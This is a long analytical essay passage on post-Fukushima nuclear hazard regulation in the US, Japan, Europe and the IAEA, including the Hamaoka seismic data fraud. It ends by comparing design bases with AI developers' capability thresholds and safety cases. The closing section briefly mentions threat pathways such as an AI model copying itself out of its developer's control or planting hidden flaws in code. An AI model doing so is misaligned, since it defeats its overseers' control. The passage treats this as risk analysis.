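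At most sites, the flood hazard exceeded the design basis for at least one kind of flood. In 2019, Bloomberg journalists read the operators' correspondence with the NRC and counted 54 plants, out of about 60, that were not designed for the flood risk they now faced. For earthquakes, the NRC asked roughly 20 sites for a full probabilistic study of what stronger shaking would do to the plant.

The most common excess among the 54 came from heavy rain falling on the site, which many older licences had hardly considered. It often meant shallow water standing near doors for a few hours, which an operator could deal with by improving seals or putting up temporary barriers. The 54 also include sites where a dam or a storm surge could put deep water around the reactor, so the count does not mean that nine out of ten American plants were in Daiichi's position. But it is strong evidence about the limits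 themselves, because most of the old flood figures turned out to be too low when the regulator had every site check them against current methods.

### The vote of January 2019

NRC staff planned to combine the two efforts in a permanent rule, 10 CFR 50.155, which would turn the orders into regulation. Their draft would have required operators to protect FLEX equipment from the re-evaluated floods and earthquakes, train staff in specified ways, hold drills and build FLEX into their emergency procedures. The Commission, the five-member body that heads the agency, published a proposed rule in November 2015 and received 20 sets of comments.

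On 24 January 2019 the commissioners approved a much shorter rule. Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events* reports that the vote was 3–2 and that operators had two years to comply. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's record of the vote, *SRM-M190124A* (2019), lists joint views by Chairman Kristine Svinicki and Commissioners Annie Caputo and David Wright, and separate views by Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns.

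The rule kept the orders' core requirement that plants maintain the resources and procedures to cool the reactor and the spent fuel and to preserve the containment after losing all their power sources and their normal way of shedding heat (World Nuclear News, *NRC issues final rule on Fukushima lessons*, 2019). The equipment must have reasonable protection against natural hazards, but only at the level in the plant's original design basis. The requirement to use the re-evaluated figures is gone.

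#### The majority's case

The majority relied on the backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, which limits the NRC's power to impose new requirements on already licensed plants. The agency can impose a requirement without weighing its cost if it is necessary for adequate protection of the public or for a plant to comply with existing rules. Otherwise the requirement must increase safety substantially, and the increase must justify the cost.

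*Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2019), by the Commission's secretary, sets out how the majority applied this test to training, drills, staffing and the integration of procedures. The majority held that the 2012 orders already gave adequate protection and that no new information had changed this, and it found that the compliance exception did not apply. It also saw no basis for concluding that adding these items to the rule would substantially increase safety, because operators were already following guidance on them.

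The memorandum leaves the re-evaluated hazards to the process that began with the 2012 letters. NRC staff were to examine each site and decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke its licence in light of the new figures. The Commission noted that much of the re-evaluation was already complete and that most safety improvements at operating plants had been in place since the end of 2016. *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that the majority also rejected the hazard requirements because the staff had not properly considered the backfit rule.

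In March 2015 the Commission had approved a staff recommendation that operators account for the re-evaluated floods in their FLEX plans. According to Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*, the majority also held that the agency should not use internal memoranda of that kind to create mandatory requirements.

This argument is serious because a cost test has no effect if the regulator can skip it by calling every improvement necessary. The site-by-site approach also suits what the re-evaluations found, because a few centimetres of rainwater and a burst dam need different responses, whereas a general rule treats both as a breach of the same duty.

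#### The dissents

Burns wrote that the final rule would "significantly weaken what will be the agency's most enduring action" in response to the accident. He thought the majority had in effect dismissed the March 2015 decision, which operators and staff had planned around for almost four years.

Baran gave his reasons at length after two Democratic senators, Tom Carper and Sheldon Whitehouse, Exchange Monitor's *Dem Senators Want Answers NRC Post Fukushima Safety Rule* reports, pressed the agency to explain the omissions. His letter to Carper of 2 May 2019, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2019) published, makes these points:

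- The Commission had repeatedly and unanimously found that standards based on the re-evaluated hazards were necessary for adequate protection. If so, the cost test did not apply, and the vote was a "complete U-turn".
- None of the comments on the proposed rule, whether from industry, states, interest groups or citizens, questioned the need to protect the equipment from the hazards at its site. The Nuclear Energy Institute had discussed with him when the provisions would take effect, not whether to have them.
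- FLEX equipment is useful only if it works when operators need it, so it must survive the event that makes them need it.
- Changes to individual plants were never meant to replace the rule. They concern the plant's permanent defences, and the possibility of such changes is no reason to leave the portable equipment at every site exposed.
- The old flood figures are mostly decades old. Climate change is altering floods, hurricanes and droughts, so a rule tied to those figures will become less adequate over time.

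Baran's third point is the most important. FLEX exists because a hazard may exceed the design basis, but the rule guarantees that the portable equipment stays dry only in floods up to the old limit. The installed generators should survive those floods, so the rule guarantees protection for FLEX mainly when the plant could do without it.

The majority can partly answer this objection, because a store can stand on higher ground than the reactor buildings and many operators had already checked their plans against the new figures. River floods usually come with days of warning, so crews can move the equipment before the water arrives, but heavy rain and dam failures come with much less. An operator that protected its store voluntarily may also stop doing so without breaking the rule.

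The two approaches also place the burden of proof differently. Under the staff's draft, the operator would have had to show that its store could withstand the new flood. Under the final rule, the NRC must show that a particular plant needs a change and that the change passes the backfit test. The result resembles Japan before 2011 in that many American plants now have two flood figures, one that is binding and a higher one that is not. But the NRC made every operator submit the higher figure and reviewed it, whereas NISA never asked for TEPCO's calculations.

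### Evidence that FLEX would work

No American plant has had a long blackout since the order took effect, so nobody has used the whole strategy in an emergency. The evidence on how well it would work comes from tests, exercises, risk calculations and what crews did in Japan.

Exercises support the timelines to some degree. Operators had to show that crews could carry out each time-critical step before its deadline, usually by walking through the step and timing its parts. These walkthroughs are good evidence that the hoses fit and the routes exist, but weaker evidence of how a night shift would perform in a flood, with roads blocked, some staff missing and families in danger. The final rule leaves out the drill requirement that would have produced more evidence, although NRC guidance still covers drills.

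The crews at Fukushima Daini restored cooling without prepared connections, but they had working instruments and one live grid line. At Daiichi, the explosion at Unit 1 damaged cables and hoses that workers had just laid for other units. The order requires a plan for every unit at once, but the plan assumes that the response succeeds at all of them, so the timeline for one reactor does not include an accident at the reactor next door.

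In test and failure records collected by plant owners, portable generators and pumps fail more often than permanent ones, partly because they stand idle for long periods. The spare set is meant to cover these failures. Suppose a site with two reactors has three sets, each set fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent. The chance that fewer than two sets work is then 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%.

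The crew may also fail to finish in time. If the chance of that is 5%, the strategy fails about 7.7% of the time. A fourth set would lower this to 5.4%, and halving the chance of crew failure would lower it to 5.2%, so training that achieved this would help about as much as another set of machines.

The location of the store can matter more than both. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a flood big enough to disable the installed generators also reaches the portable ones. The chance that FLEX fails then rises from 7.7% to about 26%, and no number of spare sets in the same building would reduce it much. All these inputs are invented, but the comparison supports Baran. The rest of the strategy depends on dry storage, which the Commission tied to the old flood figures. FLEX is worth having even with that weakness, because in this example it would still prevent about three out of four meltdowns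 in such floods.

Risk analysts have begun to count portable FLEX equipment in their assessments of nuclear plants, and the Nuclear Energy Institute published guidance on this in 2016. Counting the equipment lowers a plant's estimated risk of core damage, which the plant can use to support a request to the NRC. For example, after an emergency generator at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona broke down in December 2016, the NRC let the reactor run for up to 62 days during repairs, partly because the operator had portable generators standing by.

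This use is reasonable in a single case, but it changes the purpose of FLEX. The portable equipment was an extra layer of protection for events that the risk assessment leaves out. If operators use it to justify running with fewer installed generators, part of that layer is used to cover ordinary breakdowns. The credit also depends on estimates of how often crews will succeed, and analysts rely on expert judgement for these because they have no record of crews doing this work in a real disaster.

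The cost of FLEX is hard to separate from that of other improvements. The industry has put its total spending after Fukushima at about $4 billion, or roughly $60 million per site. The NRC's figure for the 2019 rule is only about $110,000 per site and $7.2 million in total, because the agency compared the rule with a baseline in which the orders already applied. It therefore counted little more than the work of checking plans against the new text. The figure is correct for the decision the Commission faced, but it is almost no use for estimating what FLEX cost.

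### The overhaul under the 2025 executive order

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. By September 2026 the agency had published more than twenty rules and proposals in response. None of those listed in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which has entries up to 1 September, is about the mitigation rule, though several affect related regulations.

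The largest is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a 553-page proposal of July 2026. Its summary of major provisions includes no change to 50.155, but the proposal would define "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" in the regulations for the first time as general terms. Draft guidance would sort events into the two groups mainly by how often the initiating event is expected, with less conservative analysis for the rarer group. The definitions would be mandatory for new applications and optional for existing plants.

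The NRC states that adopting the definition would not change the treatment of events that specific regulations already cover, such as station blackout. But it could remove some other events from consideration altogether if the applicant finds them not credible. The industry had asked for something similar in the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), which calls for clear probability thresholds for the events and hazards that a design must consider, and for guidance on handling unlikely events through defence in depth.

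A frequency threshold makes reviews more predictable, and designers have good reason not to spend money on events that will almost certainly never happen. But a threshold is only as reliable as the frequency estimates it is applied to. Going by TEPCO's 2006 trial calculation, a threshold of one in 100,000 per year would have excluded a 10-metre tsunami at Daiichi. A rule like 50.155 does not rely on such an estimate, because it requires plants to cope with a loss of power however unlikely the cause appears. Safety depends more on that rule as thresholds are applied more strictly.

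Hale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, lists the main changes in a September 2026 proposal for existing plants. They include a more graded approach to earthquake design and an update to how the NRC sets new or revised requirements for existing facilities, which the backfit rule governs. The list does not include changes to the mitigation rule. Hale does not say whether the update would make new requirements easier or harder to impose. The executive order suggests it would make them harder to impose, at least for reactors under construction, since it calls for "stringent thresholds" before the NRC can demand design changes. If the final text applies the same approach to operating plants, it will weaken the site-by-site process that the 2019 majority offered as the substitute for a general duty.

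The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Sunset Rule* (2025) also adds conditional expiry dates to certain rules under a separate executive order. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* singles out the rule that requires designers of new reactors to assess the crash of a large aircraft. That rule arose from the same concern as the B.5.b measures, which the NRC moved into 50.155 in 2019.

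The Nuclear Innovation Alliance gives 26 February 2027 as the expected date for the final version of the July proposal and 31 March 2027 for the September one. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, is aiming for the Commission to review the final version of the July proposal around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

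## New hazard rules in Japan, Europe and at the IAEA

The American rule leaves each plant's old flood limit in force and makes operators prepare for the loss of power and cooling. Regulators in Japan and Europe ask for similar preparations, but they also had operators redo the hazard estimates. In Japan, a reactor cannot restart until it has passed a review against the new estimate.

### Japan's 2013 standards

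The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), an independent commission, replaced NISA in September 2012. A law passed that June gave it the power to backfit, which NISA had lacked. Operators must now keep licensed plants up to current standards, and the NRA can order a plant that falls short to stop operating. The new standards took effect on 8 July 2013, according to the NRA's annual report for fiscal 2025.

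An operator now chooses its design tsunami in roughly these steps:

1. It lists everything that could send a large tsunami to the site, including landslides, volcanoes and combinations such as an earthquake that sets off a landslide.
2. It sizes each source from the geology of the plate boundary and from large tsunamis anywhere in the world. The NRA's review guide gives reference magnitudes as high as about 9.6 for the trenches off Japan.
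3. It varies the sources and takes the highest and lowest water levels at the site, much as in the JSCE method.
4. It checks that the result exceeds the traces of past tsunamis, including sand layers.
5. It estimates the annual frequency of exceedance for reference.

The second step changes the most. TEPCO's governing earthquake in 2002 had a magnitude of 8.0, and a magnitude 9.6 earthquake releases about 250 times as much energy. Operators can also no longer leave out a stretch of trench just because nobody has recorded a large earthquake there. The method is still deterministic, because the frequency in the last step does not determine the height.

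Operators must keep the design tsunami off the ground where safety equipment stands, either by having that ground high enough or by building a wall. They must also seal important rooms in case water gets in. Severe-accident measures, voluntary before 2011, are now compulsory. They include backup power and water supplies, mobile equipment stored away from the reactor, and a separate facility from which staff can cool the reactor after an attack such as a deliberate aircraft crash.

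The NRA has also applied new findings to plants that had already passed its review. In December 2018 part of a volcano in Indonesia collapsed into the sea and caused a tsunami without a large earthquake, so people on the coast got no warning. Staff at Kansai Electric's Takahama plant relied on tsunami warnings to know when to close the gates on its seawater channel. The NRA had the company reconsider landslide tsunamis there and change how it operated the gates.

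The duty is limited in practice because the NRA gives operators time to comply. They have five years to build the separate facility, and in March 2020 Kyushu Electric had to shut down a reactor at its Sendai plant for missing the deadline. In October 2025 the utilities asked for three more years, citing changed working conditions in the construction industry. The NRA refused because they gave no concrete, quantitative grounds.

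However, most reactors had overrun the five years, and in April 2026 the NRA decided that the period will start when the main plant passes its final check before use, instead of when the NRA approves its construction plan. At Onagawa Unit 2 those dates are about three years apart, so the change gives the reactor as much extra time as the extension that the NRA had refused.

### Walls, restarts and a rejection

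Tohoku Electric's design tsunami for Onagawa rose from 13.6 to 23.1 metres under the new standards. The company built a wall about 800 metres long that rises to 29 metres above sea level, and restarted Unit 2 in October 2024. The estimate for Tokai Daini tripled from 5.7 to 17.1 metres.

By September 2026, 15 of Japan's 54 pre-accident reactors had resumed operation, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). They include Unit 6 at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, which restarted in January 2026.

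In November 2024 the NRA rejected an application for the first time, for Unit 2 of the Japan Atomic Power Company's Tsuruga plant on the Sea of Japan. The standards forbid important buildings directly above a fault that may still move, and the operator has to show that the fault has not moved in the last 120,000 to 130,000 years. Geologists had found an active fault about 300 metres north of the reactor, and the company could not rule out that it continued under the building.

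Uncertainty about a fault therefore counted against the plant, whereas TEPCO had treated uncertainty about the trench as a reason to keep its existing estimate for Fukushima Daiichi.

During the Tsuruga review, the NRA also discovered that the company had rewritten descriptions of drill cores in its documents without saying so. The NRA twice suspended its work on the application. Both the rejection and the discovery depended on evidence that the company itself had collected.

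### Hamaoka

Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant stands on the Pacific coast of central Japan, above the Nankai Trough, where the government expects a very large earthquake. After 2011 the company built a 22-metre sea wall, and in 2014 and 2015 it applied to restart Units 3 and 4. In September 2023 the NRA broadly accepted its design ground motion, the strongest shaking the plant must withstand, of 1,200 gal, or about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity. In October 2024 the NRA accepted a design tsunami of about 25 metres, which is higher than the wall.

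On 5 January 2026 Chubu announced that it might have underestimated the shaking. According to the NRA's annual *3.11 Report* (2026), an informant had contacted the agency in February 2025 through its official channel for safety reports. NRA staff began questioning Chubu in May, and on 18 December the company told them that its internal investigation had also confirmed misconduct.

The misconduct concerned the statistical Green's function method, which engineers use to simulate the shaking from a large earthquake. They divide the fault into patches, simulate a small earthquake on each and add up the results. The inputs include random numbers, so every run gives a different wave. Chubu told the NRA that it generated 20 waves for each case and used the one closest to the average.

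Nuclear Engineering International reports that NRA inspectors found the operator had asked a contractor to pick favourable results from more than 1,000 waves, and in some cases from nearly 30,000. A committee of outside lawyers later found that employees had chosen the "representative" wave first and then picked 19 others that made it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026).

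To illustrate how much such a choice can matter, suppose the logarithm of simulated waves' strength has a standard deviation of 0.3, which means the waves vary around their average by about 30%. The average of 20 waves then varies by only 0.3/√20, or about 7%.

- If an operator sorts 1,000 waves into 50 sets of 20 and reports the weakest set, it can expect a result about 14% below the true average.
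- With 30,000 waves, and so 1,500 sets, the result is about 20% too low.
- If it starts with a wave one standard deviation below the average and surrounds it with suitable others, the result is 26% too low. A pool of 1,000 waves contains about 160 that are at least this weak.

In each case the regulator would receive 20 waves with the chosen one in the middle, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the selection.

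The committee found improper practices in at least 208 of the 225 assessments it examined. It concluded that the falsification had begun by about 2012, and that senior managers had dismissed internal warnings in 2019 and 2021. Staff had felt pressure from management over delays to the restart. The NRA's inspectors found that Chubu had rewritten the data behind 69 of the 225 assessments after the agency started asking questions. Shinsuke Yamanaka, the NRA's chairman, said he sensed "malicious intent".

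According to The Star's *Japan’s nuclear watchdog starts probe of plant operator’s HQ over data fraud* (2026), the NRA stopped the review on 14 January 2026 because it could no longer trust the documents. It also discussed penalties as severe as revoking the plant's installation permit. The same day, it ordered Chubu to report the facts and root causes and to search for similar cases in the same application. The confirmed misconduct concerns earthquake shaking, and the NRA has not announced that Chubu manipulated the tsunami estimate.

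Chubu withdrew its applications on 25 September. Jiji Press (September 2026) reports that this was the first withdrawal caused by an operator's misconduct, and that the company still intends to reapply. The NRA would then start its review from the beginning, after more than ten years of work on the first, according to a second Jiji report. On 26 November Chubu submitted an improvement plan to the industry minister and announced disciplinary action against seven former executives (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026)).

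Japanese operators therefore still shape their own hazard estimates. The NRA demands much more than NISA did and reviews every figure, but the operator chooses which calculations to submit. At Fukushima Daiichi, TEPCO's managers set aside an unfavourable result that their engineers had calculated. At Hamaoka, staff kept unfavourable results out of the calculation that the NRA saw. Stricter review may have made this more tempting, because a high figure could now delay a restart by years.

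The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center argues that the NRA should at least have checked the underlying data and how Chubu had produced them. The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026) quotes Hiroshi Yamagata, a professor of safety engineering, who blames weak oversight within the company, in a field that few people understand.

The two explanations are connected, since the same lack of specialists also limits the regulator. An IAEA review team that visited in early 2026 praised the NRA's transparency but advised it to secure the expertise it needs for independent decisions. The NRA could also check for this kind of fraud with less work than repeating the whole study, by choosing the random numbers itself or rerunning a few of the simulations. The NRA has said it will consider changes to its review process.

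### The European stress tests

Two weeks after the Fukushima accident, European Union leaders asked for a safety check of all the bloc's nuclear plants. The European Commission and the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group agreed on the method in May 2011. Operators assessed their plants by the end of October, national regulators reviewed the results, and teams from other countries reviewed the regulators' work. Switzerland and Ukraine also took part.

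The stress tests required operators to assume stronger and stronger earthquakes or higher and higher floods, instead of starting from a new worst credible event, and to state at what level the plant would suffer severe fuel damage. Operators also had to assume the loss of all power, the loss of the normal heat sink, and then both together, whatever the cause, and work out how long they would have before the fuel was damaged. At each stage they had to identify cliff edges and say what could be done about them.

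This method would have been useful at Daiichi because it does not require agreement on which earthquake to assume. An engineer with the plant's drawings could have found the cliff edge at +10 m while seismologists were still debating what earthquakes the trench could produce.

In October 2012 the Commission reported that operators at four reactors in two countries would have less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or the heat sink. It also found that many plants had not yet fully installed equipment for severe accidents. France went furthest in response: its regulator required every plant to have a "hardened core" of equipment able to survive events well beyond the design basis. For earthquakes, this meant withstanding shaking at least 50% stronger than the plant's design earthquake, and no weaker than the shaking expected once in 20,000 years. EDF built an extra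 protected diesel generator for each of its 56 reactors.

The tests had weaknesses too. Operators had about five months to complete them, so they based many of the margins on engineering judgement instead of new calculations. The tests had no pass mark, and each country decided what to improve. Operators could also overstate their own margins, although inspectors from other countries then read the results and visited some of the plants.

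### One in ten thousand per year

The stress tests showed that European countries had chosen their design events in different ways. The reviewers asked for guidance on natural hazards from the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), in which national regulators agree on common safety requirements. In 2014, WENRA added a chapter on these hazards to its reference levels for existing reactors.

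Under these levels, each design-basis event should have an annual exceedance frequency of no more than one in 10,000. If analysts cannot calculate this with acceptable certainty, the operator must choose an event and justify that designing for it provides equivalent safety. The design event must also exceed historical extremes by a sufficient margin. Operators must then examine more severe events, identify cliff edges and find reasonable improvements. They must review the hazards at least every ten years, or sooner if significant new information appears.

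WENRA's reference levels are commitments among regulators, and each country has to put them into its own rules. They address two of the weaknesses at Daiichi, where the tsunami height in the plant's licence had no stated frequency and nothing obliged TEPCO to revisit it.

One objection is that nobody has 10,000 years of records, and a short record with no events is weak evidence against rare ones, as it was off Fukushima. At the usual 95% confidence level, *n* years without an event rule out only frequencies above about 3/*n* per year, or about one in 130 for a 400-year record. Sand layers that go back 3,000 years could lower this limit to one in 1,000, but ruling out anything above one in 10,000 would take 30,000 years without an event.

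Analysts do not simply count events, of course. For storm surges, for example, they fit a curve to the highest water level of each year and extend it. A common form gives the level that the sea exceeds once in *T* years as approximately:

*x*(*T*) = μ + (σ/ξ) × (*T*^ξ − 1)

μ sets the typical yearly maximum, σ sets the spread, and ξ determines how fast the level rises as storms get rarer. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes μ + σ ln *T*. The table uses an invented coast with μ = 2 metres and σ = 0.3 metres.

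| ξ | Level exceeded once in 100 years | Level exceeded once in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 3.1 m | 3.8 m |
| 0 | 3.4 m | 4.8 m |
| 0.1 | 3.8 m | 6.5 m |

A century of measurements typically leaves an uncertainty of nearly 0.1 in ξ, which is too large to distinguish these three curves reliably. They differ by less than 0.7 metres for the hundred-year storm but by 2.7 metres for the design event, so the choice of ξ determines whether the water reaches the buildings on a site at 5 metres.

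Defenders of the benchmark reply that analysts can lengthen the record with geological evidence, such as the sand layers at Sendai. Analysts can also combine data from many similar places, so that 50 coasts with 200 years each give 10,000 coast-years. Combining data works only if the coasts are alike and their storms are mostly independent, and one large storm often hits many coasts at once. The NRA also pools data when it draws on large earthquakes around the world for its reference magnitudes.

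Some hazards also have physical limits. A storm can raise the sea only so far, and a trench's length limits the size of the earthquakes it can produce. However, experts misjudged this limit off Fukushima by taking the largest recorded earthquake for the largest possible one.

The best reply is that the one-in-10,000 figure is meant to make protection more even across plants and hazards, and it can do that without being exact. This is a fair defence of the figure as a target, but it fails if an operator treats the calculated height as a level the sea will not exceed. WENRA's requirement to study larger events therefore matters more than the precision of the curve.

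### Design extension conditions

The IAEA made a similar change to its design standards for nuclear plants. Since 2012 these have required designers to plan for "design extension conditions", which are accidents more severe than those in the design basis, such as a station blackout or a core melt. Designers may use realistic assumptions for these conditions, instead of the deliberately pessimistic ones used for the design basis, but must keep any radioactive release within acceptable limits.

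A revision in 2016 dealt more directly with natural hazards. It requires a margin for hazards more severe than those the designers chose, but only for the equipment that ultimately prevents a large or early release.

Standards for particular hazards followed. IAEA's *Design Considerations for Nuclear Power Plants Against Tsunamis*, published in June 2025, describes how to design against a design-basis tsunami and then check the result against larger ones. It combines a deterministic design with probabilistic methods, and asks designers to assess and prevent cliff edges at both levels. Other points come directly from the 2011 accident:

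- Every unit on a site with several reactors needs its own safety systems.
- Portable equipment has to work in the conditions of a severe accident.
- Designers should consider the speed of the water, floating debris, shifting sand, a retreating sea and fires that a tsunami starts, as well as its height. A fire of this kind broke out in Kesennuma, a port north of Onagawa, in 2011.

The publication is non-binding expert advice, but it lists national safety goals that show why a design height alone is insufficient. Japan's goal for core damage is less than one in 10,000 per reactor per year, and Canada's is less than one in 100,000. If floods above a plant's design height had a frequency of exactly one in 10,000 per year and always caused a meltdown, floods alone would bring the plant to Japan's limit. To meet Canada's goal, a plant with the same design height would have to survive more than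 nine in ten of those floods, even if nothing else could damage the core.

### If the estimate is wrong again

The approaches differ most in how much depends on the hazard figure.

| Approach | Who produces the figure | Protection if the event is larger | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's 2013 standards | The operator, with NRA review | Sealed rooms, mobile equipment and the separate facility | About 570 billion yen for Onagawa Unit 2, and years of lost output |
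| European stress tests and WENRA levels | The operator, with review by its national regulator and, in the tests, by foreign teams | Improvements chosen after finding the cliff edges | €30 million to €200 million per reactor, by the Commission's 2012 estimate |
| IAEA standards | Depends on the country | A margin for the equipment that prevents a large release | Depends on the country |

Onagawa is now safer against any tsunami up to 29 metres than it was in 2011. Its ground used to be higher than its design tsunami, but the new design tsunami is about 9 metres above the ground, so the plant depends on the wall. A wave that came over the top would flood the site, and the wall could then hold the water in. The estimate grew by a factor of 1.7 between 2002 and the new standards, and the same growth again would bring it to 39 metres. Such a jump is much less likely this time, because the new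 figure already assumes an earthquake of about magnitude 9. If a wave that high did come, the reactor's safety would depend on the sealed rooms and the equipment on high ground.

The European method is more robust against a wrong estimate because it involves finding the cliff edge even if no one expects the water to reach it. Its effect on safety depends on what each country then requires. France required protected equipment for larger events, while other countries relied more on portable pumps and generators, much as American plants do under FLEX.

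The cost comparison is rough because the European figure was an early estimate, Onagawa faces much larger waves, and its costs include strengthening against earthquakes. Even so, upgrading one reactor there cost about 17 times the top of the European range. Most of Japan's reactors also stood idle for a decade or more while utilities burned imported fuel instead.

Much of the cost in Japan depends on the hazard estimate, because a higher estimate means a taller wall and stronger supports for pipes and equipment. Operators therefore have a financial reason to keep the estimate low, as the Hamaoka case illustrates. They would gain little by understating the hazard for a battery room on high ground, because its cost hardly changes with the estimate.

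## What the case implies for safety limits on advanced AI

Like TEPCO, companies that develop the most capable AI models have to decide how severe an event to prepare for before anything like it has happened, and they make most of the estimates themselves. Several of them publish limits on dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They test new models against these limits and plan stronger safeguards for any model that exceeds one.

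### What plays the part of a design basis

Governments do not license AI models the way they license reactors, so no model has a design basis in the legal sense. Four practices serve some of the same purposes.

| At a nuclear plant | In AI development | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| List of possible earthquakes and floods | Threat scenarios | The routes to catastrophe that a developer has decided to study |
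| Design tsunami height | Capability threshold | A level of dangerous ability at which the developer has committed to stronger safeguards |
| Tsunami simulations | Capability tests | Experiments meant to show whether a model has reached a threshold |
| Safety analysis behind a licence | Safety case | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use |

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses versions of all four. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* pairs capability thresholds with the safeguards that reaching them would require. Its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, works much like a safety case. In one part, Anthropic uses eight numbered claims to argue that misaligned models, which act in ways their developer did not intend, pose little risk of catastrophe. The seventh claim is "Threat modeling is sufficient". The JSCE method depended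 on a similar claim, that its eight zones contained every earthquake that mattered.

Zvi Mowshowitz disputes this claim in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a long commentary published on his blog. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself out of the company's control or planting hidden flaws in code. Mowshowitz finds the list plausible but denies that ruling out these eight rules out everything else. He would find the argument more convincing if Anthropic had built its defences without these pathways in mind, because the list would then be a fair sample of the threats it had not anticipated.

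Suppose the eight listed pathways account for 90% of the risk and safeguards make them a hundred times less likely. The total risk falls only about ninefold, because 0.9% of the original risk remains from the listed pathways and 10% from the others. Better safeguards against the same eight pathways would hardly lower it further.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) adapts to AI the methods that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate accident risks. An assessor reviews an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can access and act on, and the areas of life it could affect. For each hazard, the assessor traces causes forward to possible harms and harms back to possible causes, then estimates the risk and records the reasoning. A report card combines the estimates.

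*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) calls this approach robust but explains that the classical methods fit AI poorly because they assume engineers can identify most failure modes in advance. A pump can fail in a limited number of ways, but a general-purpose model can do things nobody thought to test.

A checklist also cannot provide frequencies. HERP could estimate from three earthquakes in 400 years, but nobody has a count of AI catastrophes, so the numbers on a report card come mostly from judgement. The two papers compare methods only in general, so the parallels below between particular decisions at Fukushima and particular AI tests are inferences that do not appear in either paper.

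### One judgement: Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 with a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, tests and risks. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) the company treats the model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, but not the higher one, CB-2. The full definitions are in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model with which it compared Opus 5.5:

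- **CB-1:** the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results.
- **CB-2:** the model can replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to new weapons. With it, a well-resourced team could do work that would otherwise mean recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

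Four questions from Fukushima apply to this judgement.

#### Which scenarios did Anthropic list?

Besides the two weapons thresholds, Anthropic considers misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and AI that automates or greatly speeds up the work of large research teams. It states these scenarios openly, so outsiders can criticise them.

The weak point is the wording of the CB-2 threshold, which Anthropic revised on 26 May 2026. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, the old wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic called the change a clarification. Mowshowitz worries that the new version covers only one path, the replacement of scarce experts.

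Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives a reason to share that worry. It cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably run offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and warns that frontier AI could accelerate them. Such a programme may already employ the specialists it needs. A model could then speed up the programme considerably without replacing any of them, and that model would not clearly cross CB-2 as currently worded.

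#### How long is the record?

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. Its list of versions shows eight by the end of May 2026, four of them from March to May 2026. Three years without a catastrophe rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one catastrophe per year. Models as capable as those of June 2026 have a four-month record, which rules out only rates above about nine per year. Nobody thinks the danger is that high, so the absence of a catastrophe so far is almost no evidence of how high it is.

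The tests are also recent. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination*, finds that the judgement on Mythos 5.1 depends on tests that need a lot of expert labour. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers know of dates from 28 May 2026.

Anthropic also relies on comparisons with earlier models. It found Opus 5.5 only modestly different from Mythos 5.1, released earlier the same month, and judged that it had not improved on several weaknesses that kept the older model below CB-2. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's autonomy tests, which he says the models have saturated.

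A series of such comparisons can hide a trend. If each model is 10% better than the last, every step looks modest, but five steps compound to a 61% improvement. In June, Anthropic had already written in the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that CB-2 was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

#### What margin is there?

A tsunami margin can be measured in metres, but CB-2 has no such unit. The closest thing is a scale from 0 to 4 on which experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 had helped them. A 3 means help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists gave the model a 3 and a third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4.

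The scale provides a fixed standard, unlike a comparison with last month's model. But the panel was small, and the chemists disagreed by more than the gap between a specialist and a world-leading expert.

Another exercise suggests a thinner margin. Five biologists, each working with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an invented engineered pathogen. The two teams that included plant disease specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best team of generalists beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. The threshold is about replacing specialists. Five teams planning a defence on paper cannot settle whether a model could replace a weapons specialist, but their results point in that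 direction.

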